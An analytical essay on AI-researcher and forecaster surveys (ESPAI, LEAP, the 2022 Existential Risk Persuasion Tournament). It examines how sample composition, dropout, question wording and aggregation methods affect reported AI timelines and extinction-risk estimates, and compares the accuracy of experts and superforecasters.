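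Survey answers differ between conferences when people choose a conference partly because of their beliefs about AI's future. For example, answers from the 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague differed from those at ICML and IJCAI. But researchers rarely choose among the six ESPAI venues based on when they expect machines to match people.

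## When forecasts move between surveys, have beliefs changed or only the sample?

In summer 2022, ESPAI respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060. Fourteen months later, a new set of respondents gave it an even chance by 2047. Researchers may have changed their minds, or the survey may have reached people who had expected earlier dates all along.

The same doubt applies to every pair of ESPAI waves, because the series is a *repeated cross-section*, meaning each wave puts the same questions to a new sample. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical since 2016 so it can report changes over time. Identical wording removes one source of false change, but it does not prevent a *composition effect*, in which the average moves because different people answered, not because anyone changed their mind.

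### How the ESPAI answers moved

Grace and colleagues give these results for the first three waves.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want AI safety research prioritized more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

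AI Impacts summed up the 2024 wave with the phrase "sooner than we thought". That suggests forecasts again moved toward earlier dates, though the phrase doesn't include a year or the size of the change. A change in the sample is hardest to rule out as a cause in this wave, because the response rate was probably about half that of 2023.

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the forecast as "about eight years shorter", because the date with a 50% chance of HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022. But six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so someone who expected HLMI in 2061 throughout would have answered 45 years in 2016 and 39 years in 2022. Comparing calendar dates avoids this problem. Even then, a one-year difference means little, since AI Impacts first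 published the 2022 date as 2059 and later as 2060.

The change between 2022 and 2023 was much larger. The forecast time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 37 to 24 years, and the equivalent time for FAOL fell from 142 to 93 years, a drop of about 35% in both cases. Different respondents answered the two questions, so a few unusual people in one group could not have caused both drops.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that the team had asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the more recent surveys and three had earlier ones. Since 2016, forecasts have therefore moved earlier for HLMI but later for most of these tasks.

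### Dividing a change into two parts

A survey's average is the sum of each group's share of the respondents times that group's own average. Let *s*₁ and *m*₁ be a group's share and average in the first survey, and *s*₂ and *m*₂ the same quantities in the second. Then

first average = Σ *s*₁*m*₁ and second average = Σ *s*₂*m*₂,

where Σ means adding up over the groups. Now imagine a survey in which the second set of people answered with the first set's opinions. Its average would be Σ *s*₂*m*₁. Going from the first survey to this imaginary one changes only the mix of people, and going from the imaginary one to the second survey changes only the opinions. So the total change is

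Σ (*s*₂ − *s*₁) × *m*₁ + Σ *s*₂ × (*m*₂ − *m*₁).

The left-hand sum is the composition part, and the right-hand sum is the belief part. With two groups, the composition part is the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups' forecasts.

The regional gap in HLMI forecasts gives a simple example. In 2016, people who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and people who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. Imagine a survey of only these two groups in which the Asian-educated share rises from 25% to 45% while both groups keep their opinions:

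- before: 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 74 = 63 years
- after: 0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 74 = 54.2 years

The forecast date moves almost nine years earlier (0.20 × 44 = 8.8), although nobody has changed their mind. A newspaper could mistakenly report that AI researchers had become much more bullish.

When opinions change as well as the sample's mix, the split between composition and belief depends slightly on which change is counted first. Suppose the Asian-educated group also moved from 30 to 25 years and the other group from 74 to 60, so that the average fell by 18.75 years, from 63 to 44.25. With the formula above, which counts the change in mix first, 8.8 years of the fall come from composition and about 10 from belief. Counting the change in opinions first gives 7 years for composition and 11.75 for belief. Neither order is more correct, so a careful analyst reports both or takes the midpoint.

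ESPAI's aggregate forecast is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the average of the groups' own 50% years. If HLMI had a constant chance of arriving each year until it came under each group's curve, the averaged curve in the first example would reach 50% at about 58 years with the original sample and about 48 with the shifted one. The composition effect would then be ten years instead of 8.8. The simple formula is therefore accurate enough to show whether an effect is large or small, but not to estimate it to the nearest year.

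### Could a different sample explain the fall of 2023?

Changes in where respondents studied probably explain little of the shift in the HLMI forecast, which moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months. Region is worth checking because it produced the largest known gap in HLMI dates and the share of authors who studied in China has been rising. In 2023, the gap between people who had studied in Asia and everyone else was 11 years. Even if the Asian-educated share rose by 20 percentage points, which is unlikely in so short a time, the average would move only 0.20 × 11 = 2.2 years earlier.

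Roughly dividing the whole change in forecasts from 2016 to 2023 between changes in belief and changes in the sample gives a similar answer. This division uses estimates of how far away each group put HLMI.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who studied in Asia | 33% | 39% |
| Their forecast | 30 years | about 17 years |
| Everyone else's forecast | about 52 years | about 28 years |
| Combined | about 45 years | about 24 years |

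The combined forecast came 21 years closer. About seven of those years are the time that passed between the surveys, and the change in the regional mix accounts for about one more. That estimate multiplies a shift of six percentage points by the gap between regions, which gives 1.3 years with a gap of 22 years and 0.7 with the 2023 gap of 11 years. Region does not explain the remaining 13 years or so.

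The four venues that ESPAI added in 2023 explain even less, about a tenth of a year. Seniority made no significant difference to HLMI dates. But these are only the recorded traits, and splitting the shift between sample and belief this way counts the effect of any unrecorded trait as a change in belief.

We can still calculate how extreme a hidden group would have to be. Suppose half of the 2023 respondents were newcomers and the other half still expected HLMI in 2060. For the average date to be 2047, the newcomers would have to expect it in 2034, 26 years earlier than others in the same profession. If the newcomers were mostly junior, the comparison by seniority would probably have revealed a gap that size, since it had about a four-in-five chance of detecting one of 18 to 21 years. If newcomers were only a quarter of respondents, they would have to expect HLMI in 2008, fifteen years before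 the survey.

A real change in beliefs explains most of the fall much better than a change in the sample. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released and AI progressed rapidly for a year, so researchers had plenty of new evidence. Forecasts later moved the same way on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions. According to Grace and colleagues, its median year for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The mix of Metaculus users can also change, because people come and go as they like, but the site doesn't use ESPAI's mailing list.

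The choice of groups matters because people can move between some groups but not others. The region where someone took their first degree never changes, so a change in the regional mix can only mean that different people answered. Research topic can change. If the share of respondents who work on language models doubled, and they expected HLMI sooner than others, the formula would count the resulting shift in the forecast as a composition effect. But many of them may have been vision researchers who switched topics after seeing what language models could do, and changed their forecasts for the same reason. The formula would then count a real change of belief as a change in the sample.

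A stable forecast can also hide changes in belief. At least four in five of the people on the 2022 list were new since the 2016 survey, yet the HLMI date moved by only one year. The newcomers may have held much the same views as the people they replaced. Or they may have been more optimistic, offsetting growing doubts among researchers who were on both lists. Two separately drawn samples are not enough to tell which happened.

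### Respondents who leave before the end

The mix of respondents can also change between a questionnaire's opening page and its later questions. The mean probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that researchers became less afraid of AI over the same months that they came to expect it sooner.

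Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. In 2022, 559 of 738 respondents answered the question about long-run outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If unworried people were more likely to quit in 2022, the remaining answers would have overstated respondents' pessimism.

Early departures cannot account for the whole fall in the mean. Even if all 179 missing people would have given the worst outcome a probability of zero, the 2022 mean would have been 559/738 × 14%, or 10.6%, which is still above the 9% of 2023. Under the same assumption, departures could account for all of the fall in the share giving at least 10%, because 559/738 × 48% is about 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure. But it is unlikely that everyone who left would have answered zero, and some of the decline is probably real.

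*Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, gives a reason for caution about small movements like these. The median respondent in its 2019 survey gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 2%, compared with 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers are unlikely to have become less worried for 2019 alone. The 2019 questions defined the machines differently, and because people favor round numbers, a small change in who answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

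### The same people three years later

A *panel* surveys the same people again, so a change in its average can't come from new respondents. In 2019 Zhang's team surveyed a new sample of authors and also recontacted everyone who had answered in 2016.

| | Authors of 2018 papers | Returning 2016 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 2,652 | 352 |
| Replied | 524 (20%) | 84 (24%) |
| Used in the HLMI forecast | 289 | 49 |
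| 2016 date for comparison | 2058 (all 2016 respondents) | 2062 (the same 49 people) |
| 2019 date | 2060 | 2076 |

The new authors gave almost the same date as the 2016 sample, but the returning respondents gave a date 14 years later than they had before. The left-hand column alone would suggest that opinion had not changed, while the right-hand column suggests that people who had been in the field for a while were losing confidence.

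The 14-year shift was not statistically significant, which implies that its standard error was about seven years or more. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no change to a delay of nearly 30 years. They still give some evidence against a large move toward earlier dates among these 49 people, which is a useful comparison with the fall that ESPAI found four years later.

Panels are normally good at detecting change, because people who gave a late date once tend to give a late date again, and those lasting differences between people drop out of the comparison. If individual answers have a standard deviation *s* and a person's two answers have a correlation *r*, the standard error of the average change among *n* returning people is

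*s* × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*),

whereas with two separate samples of *n* people it is *s* × √(2/*n*). With a correlation of 0.5, the 49 returning respondents would measure a change as precisely as two fresh samples of 98 people each. That they still couldn't establish a 14-year shift suggests that their answers varied enormously or that many people's second answer had little to do with their first.

The people who replied again were also not typical of the 2016 respondents. Only 14% of them had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply again. People who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates in 2016, and in the 2019 sample of new authors their forecasts were 49% shorter than those of people who had studied in North America. The shortage of such people in the returning group is consistent with that group's 2016 forecasts for HLMI being four years later than the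 full sample's. By the composition formula, this shortage would account for two or three of those four years.

The regional shortage cannot explain the move from 2062 to 2076, because the same 49 people gave both dates. It does limit what we can infer from the move about everyone else. The 49 were 14% of the original respondents. If the other 303 had brought their dates forward by two or three years on average, the average date for the whole 2016 sample would have stayed about the same.

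#### Different questions, different averages

The comparison between the two columns is also weakened by a difference in the questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* asked the returning respondents about HLMI in its 2016 wording but asked the new authors about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The second target is easier, so people with unchanged beliefs should have given an earlier date for it, but the date was two years later.

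The new authors may also have been more cautious than the 2016 sample, and the easier question may have hidden this. In that case, both columns show a move toward later dates, and the difference between them is partly due to the wording. Alternatively, respondents may have paid little attention to the exact definition. Giving each wording to a random half of each group would have separated these explanations. Because each group received only one wording, the survey could not cleanly distinguish a change in the sample from a change in beliefs, though its design was otherwise close to ideal for doing so.

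Forecasts can also change because of how a team averages the answers. The table gives a forecast of 2058 for the 2016 survey, while Grace and colleagues give 2061. The 2019 team, Zhang and colleagues, had reanalyzed the 2016 answers with a different method. Instead of averaging the respondents' curves, they described each person's curve by two numbers, its shape and its scale, and took the median of each across all respondents. This gives less weight to extreme answers.

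A three-year difference is small, but the method seems to matter more for some questions. When Grace and colleagues on the ESPAI team published the 2016 results, they reported a forecast that AI would write a bestselling book by 2049. The 2019 paper gives the 2016 forecast for a *New York Times* bestseller as 2059, probably because of the change in method. Its own respondents said 2034. Researchers had clearly become more optimistic about machine-written novels, which the team linked to new language models, but the forecast moved by 15 or 25 years depending on which 2016 figure is used.

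Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that producing a forecast date from a survey requires judgment both in fitting a curve to each response and in combining the curves. Dates from different years can be compared fairly only if the same judgments were applied to both. When a date changes from one report to the next, it is worth checking whether the older figure has also changed.

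### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members monthly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes its expert members as top AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the general public. No published list of papers determines who counts as a top scientist or an industry leader, so selection depends largely on the institute's judgment, whereas ESPAI uses a venue rule. Because the experts come from several professions, their average forecast also depends on the ratio of economists to computer scientists.

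In its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first wave, about nine months earlier. Members gave probabilities for the level AI will reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans.

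| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people in those groups who completed both waves, so new recruits cannot have caused the increases. A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to each expert moving a fifth of their probability up by one level. That was enough to raise the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which halved the distance between the two groups.

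The averages don't show that individual forecasts moved in both directions. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Some may have drawn opposite lessons from the same nine months of AI news, but others may have forgotten their first answer and given a new one. Both would look like changes of mind in the panel data. Asking a random part of the panel the same question again after two weeks, when little has happened, would show how much answers vary on their own.

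The post's title refers to new timelines, but the repeated question was about the size of AI's impact by a fixed date, and the post gives no earlier forecast to compare with its AGI dates. For AGI, LEAP asked when more than half of its own panelists would agree that it exists. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it does happen, expected it by 2050. Members were therefore forecasting a vote of the panel, which could come years earlier or later depending on who is on the panel by then.

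The main uncertainty in the comparison is dropout. The institute reports on the 264 who stayed but does not say in the same post how many experts took the first wave and missed the eighth, or how many of the 264 come from each profession. If a quarter of the original experts had left, the whole original group would show no increase only if those who left had lowered their forecasts by an average of 0.60, three times as much as the others raised theirs, which is improbable. But a smaller difference between those who left and those who stayed could easily have made the true rise 0.15 or 0.25 instead of 0.20. If economists dropped out more than AI scientists did, the result would also describe a different mix of professions from the one LEAP recruited.

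### When the panel no longer resembles the field

Unlike a fresh sample, a panel keeps the same members while the profession around it changes. The respondents whom Zhang's team recontacted in 2019 had joined the 2016 list because of papers they published in 2015. The 2016 ESPAI survey went to 1,634 people, and the 2019 team wrote to 2,652 people who had published in 2018. Even if all 1,634 had still been publishing at the two conferences, they would have made up at most 62% of the newer list. The returning group could show how beliefs had changed among people who published in 2015, but not what those who published in 2018 believed.

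A panel becomes less representative of the field over time. One recruited from ICML authors in 2015, when the conference accepted 270 papers, would today represent a small and fairly senior part of a conference that accepts more than 6,500. Its members would also have experienced the same changes in the field and become older and more established, and some would have left research. If their forecasts later moved, it could be because the evidence had changed or because people become more cautious as their careers go on, and researchers could not tell which from the panel alone.

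Answering questions also changes respondents. Fewer than one in ten of the 2023 ESPAI respondents had given a great deal of thought to when machines would reach human level. A LEAP member who has answered questions about AI every month for a year has had to think about such things repeatedly, and may follow the news differently as a result. That probably makes the member a better forecaster, but it also makes them less like the scientists and economists the panel is supposed to represent, most of whom have never filled in one of its questionnaires.

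Job changes create a subtler problem for any panel that reports its results by group. Suppose five academics expect AGI in 2035, 2050, 2050, 2050 and 2050, an average of 2047, and four company researchers all expect it in 2030. Then the academic who said 2035 joins a company. If the survey team moves that person to the company group, the academic average becomes 2050 and the company average becomes 2031. Both groups now appear to expect AGI later, though nobody has changed their forecast. If the team keeps the person in the academic group, the averages stay the same, but the academic average now includes a company employee.

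Adding new members each year keeps a panel closer to the field, but it also brings the composition effect back into the panel's overall average. The comparison over time then has to use the people who took part in both waves, as LEAP's did, while the newest members show what the profession thinks now.

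## Which group's forecasts deserve the most weight?

A person can be an AI expert in three ways. A researcher may know how to build AI systems, a forecaster may be good at estimating probabilities, and a specialist in AI safety or policy may know the arguments about how AI will affect society. Skill in one of these is only weak evidence of skill in another. For example, someone who trains language models may never have checked a prediction against the outcome.

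| Group | What gets a person in | Ability this mostly selects for |
|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | A paper at a listed venue | Building AI |
| Fellows and most cited authors | Honors or citations earned over a career | Building AI, sometimes with older methods |
| Frontier-lab researchers | A job at the company | Building AI, with access to unreleased models |
| Attendees of AGI conferences | An interest in general AI | Knowing the arguments, and often building AI |
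| Specialists in AI risk | Work or publications on the subject | Knowing the arguments |
| Superforecasters | A measured record of accurate forecasts | Forecasting |

Only the superforecasters were selected for the accuracy of their past forecasts. However, they made those forecasts in tournaments with short-term questions, and no one has a track record of predicting what happens decades after a new technology arrives.

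### Experts as forecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that such disagreement raised the question of what "expert" even meant. Tetlock then spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that their forecasts were little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than well-read people from other fields.

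Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. In 2011 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers in a four-year forecasting contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they put the top 2% of their forecasters in teams and easily beat the other entrants, including professional intelligence analysts. Tetlock called this top group superforecasters. He found that subject expertise mattered less than habits of mind, such as being willing to change one's view when the facts change.

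In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not tell experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from old predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and laypeople published similar dates is good evidence that a published date does not deserve more weight because an expert gave it. It does not show that the two groups always think alike, because people who publish predictions are a self-selected group. When Toby Walsh asked specialists and lay readers the same question in 2017, the specialists' dates were decades later. Nor do similar dates prove that the experts knew nothing, since laypeople may have taken their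 dates from experts.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, brought together about 170 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. The AI experts estimated a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the superforecasters estimated 0.38%. The subject experts typically worked on existential risks in universities, laboratories or think tanks, so they were not a sample of conference authors.

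*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined separate online groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and members of the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

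Grace and colleagues give these results for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts (15 people) | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

Experts on nuclear and biological risk gave nearly the same answer as the AI experts, although they had no special knowledge of AI. This suggests that knowing how AI works was not the main reason for the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. All the expert groups contained people who had chosen to work on possible catastrophes, and such people may be more inclined to take other catastrophic risks seriously. They may also have learned something general about how catastrophes happen.

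Months of debate did not bring the two sides together, and humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the argument either. The AI experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1. Extinction would favor the experts by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

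Karger and colleagues also found that wording can matter far more than expertise. They gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them for odds in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Nobody has shown that the change in wording would affect experts as much.

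### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions due to resolve within a few years, and 38 of them now have answers. Four of the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concern AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
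| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' measures how strongly each row favors the experts, and the ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, these would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four outcomes had the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so the combined evidence is probably much closer to a single ratio of between two and four.

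Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in green technology, and there their forecasts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. So experts may have done better on AI partly because they generally tend to expect rapid change, which happened to be right for AI.

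Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual experts and superforecasters could not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

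The institute then checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with how worried they were about the long run. A correlation would have been a reason to give the more accurate participants' views on extinction extra weight, but it was close to zero for every risk examined. However, accuracy in forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgment about AI, and four related AI results are too few to identify the people who understood AI best.

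A more informative result is due by 2030. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance while experts gave it 9%. The result will favor the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he does not.

#### Results from 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it, by a small margin. Todd also underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's experts were too slow as well. In late 2025, their median forecast was that the best score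 on a hard coding test would reach 33% by the end of 2030, but a new model matched that soon after the survey closed.

When progress is fast, whoever predicted the fastest progress looks most accurate, whether their forecast came from knowledge or enthusiasm. The ranking might reverse if progress slowed. Still, experts and superforecasters rank in the same order in Todd's comparison as in the tournament, which makes it less likely that the tournament's result on its four AI questions was a fluke.

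Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, helped score another set of forecasts, made at the start of 2025 for the end of that year. The 421 forecasters had mostly found the survey through social media and a newsletter, which makes for a very poor sampling frame by the standards of coverage error. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Yet their median forecast for the best model's score on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. They underestimated both the result on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual) and the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual).

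A group of people who don't represent their profession can still make good forecasts. The people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Forecasters who disagree about the next few decades may agree about the next year, and in that case their short-term accuracy can't show whose long-term view is right.

Some AI systems are now also skilled at short-term forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several were statistically tied with superforecasters on the benchmark in July 2026, though the comparison relied on human forecasts from 2024. In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI programs, but by a margin small enough to be chance. These systems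 have no record on distant events either.

### Does thinking about AI make people worry?

Many conference authors have given little thought to AI's effects on society, so one might want to give more weight to those who have thought about them more. In the 2023 ESPAI, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who said they had thought a lot about how machines smarter than people would affect society put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%. Among the 621 who had given it little or very little thought, 34% did.

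These percentages do not fit the other published results, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. If the percentages are right, about 1,000 people in the two groups gave more than 10%. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030, gave 10% or more. That leaves fewer than 30 of the roughly 970 who had thought about it a moderate amount, or about 3%, which is implausible for a group that falls between those at 34% and 71%. Grace and colleagues also report a median of 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less, but a group in which 71% answered above 10% can't have a median of 5%.

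The difference is more believable on the separate question about extinction or similar disempowerment, where the median was 9% for people who had thought a lot and 5% for people who had thought little. AI Impacts describes the first group's answers as "similar and somewhat higher", which is a fairer summary than the comparison of 71% with 34%.

#### What researchers know about AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their own familiarity with certain ideas, but did not test what they knew. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about 10% replied.

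| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem (making AI pursue what people want) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (AI systems with different goals seeking the same means, such as staying switched on) | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization (a basic idea in machine learning theory) | 43% |
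| Markov random fields (a statistical model) | 41% |

People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to dismiss the danger from AI. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

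The evidence that familiarity with AI safety concepts shapes views on catastrophic risk is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. It had almost no relation to whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as 77% did. People can also know the idea without knowing the term, since 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

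How Field built the list may explain much of the correlation. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through a fellowship program. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, and academics averaged 3.27. If the safety researchers also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points above everyone else's, and both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, the full sample would show a correlation of about −0.2 even if knowledge and opinion were unrelated within either group.

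#### Two explanations

Researchers who look closely at the arguments about AI risk may find them stronger than expected and become more worried, in which case the forecasts of those who have thought most about the risk deserve the most weight. Or the worry may come first, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about the danger, just as people who already expect AGI soon have a reason to work on it. A survey would then find a strong link between thought and worry even if nobody had changed their mind.

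Both explanations predict the patterns in ESPAI and in Field's survey, because each survey measured how much respondents had thought about the subject and how worried they were at the same time. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result. To tell the explanations apart, someone other than the respondents would have to judge who thinks about the subject.

Field ran a small test of whether short readings change people's opinions about AI. He randomly gave each respondent one of four, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Worry rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

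The 2022 tournament was a stronger test in some ways. Its organizers chose superforecasters for their accuracy rather than an interest in AI, and had them spend dozens of hours debating existential risks with worried experts. The superforecasters still gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance, so thinking about the subject does not reliably make people concerned, even when they hear the case for concern. The experts may still have been right, and the superforecasters slow to see it, as they were with AI's progress in mathematics.

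The ESPAI result is some evidence against the idea that researchers say "5%" only because they are unused to small probabilities. If that were so, people who had thought more about the subject should have given much lower numbers, and they did not. But those who concluded that the risk was tiny may have stopped thinking about it.

### Three positions on the forecasts

Grace and colleagues hold that AI researchers are not reliable forecasters but are among the people best placed to make informed guesses. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Katja Grace adds that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology relies on some view of the future, and the combined guess of many informed people is often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The scoring supports this position for AI progress over a few years, where the experts were clearly more accurate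 than the superforecasters and the public. The simple trend rules are a serious rival, but they need a past trend to extend, and human extinction has none.

On another view, researchers' opinions matter whether or not their forecasts are accurate, because researchers shape the technology through their choice of what to work on, and governments listen to them. In 2023, ESPAI asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Neither a superforecaster's record nor the accuracy of the respondents' dates matters for that question. This view supports surveying a broad list of researchers, but it doesn't support relying on their estimate of when HLMI will arrive.

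The skeptical position, that no group has earned trust on the long-run questions, is the best supported of the three for human extinction. People who know more about AI have forecast AI benchmarks better, but nobody has shown that they forecast catastrophe better, and in the tournament general accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the risk. Frontier-lab staff know more about unreleased models, but that knowledge is mainly relevant to what AI will be able to do soon.

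Someone who still needs a single number can take a weighted average of the two groups' forecasts. Giving the tournament's AI experts a quarter of the weight and its superforecasters the rest yields 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.38, or about 1%. Equal weights yield 1.7%. Any weighting of these two groups gives an estimate between 0.38% and 3%, a range of about a factor of eight, whereas the change of wording moved the college graduates' answers by a factor of nearly a million.

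## How should a survey choose and describe its experts?

A list of conference authors contains too few frontier-lab researchers to report on separately, and some groups on it reply more often than others. Survey statisticians have standard methods for both problems, but each method reduces precision somewhat or depends on information about the population that AI surveys often lack.

### Deciding how many answers to get from each group

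In *stratified sampling*, a survey team divides its list into groups and decides in advance how many people to draw from each. Suppose a long list is 80% academics and 20% company researchers, and the team can collect 200 answers. A simple random draw would include about 40 company researchers. If 60% of them held some view, the margin of error on that figure would be about 15 points. Drawing 100 people from each group would cut the margin to about 10 points.

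The overall figure becomes less precise in return. If 30% of academics hold the view, the share for the whole list is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36%, and its margin of error rises from about 6.5 points to about 7.5. The team also has to weight each group by its share of the list, because a plain average of the 200 answers would be 45%.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares AI experts with American adults. For the public survey, the center invited every Hispanic man, Black man and Asian adult on its standing panel to get more precise results for those groups. It then weighted their answers to match each group's share of the population.

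ESPAI already writes to everyone on its list, so it cannot draw more people from a small group, but it could put more effort into that group. Pew, for example, paid its panel members between $5 and $15, depending on how hard their group was to reach. ESPAI could also change who gets which question. It sends most questions to at most a random half of respondents, so 150 lab employees would give at most about 75 answers to each. Sending the main questions to all 150 would give 150 answers to each, but would make those employees' questionnaire longer.

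### Correcting for who replied

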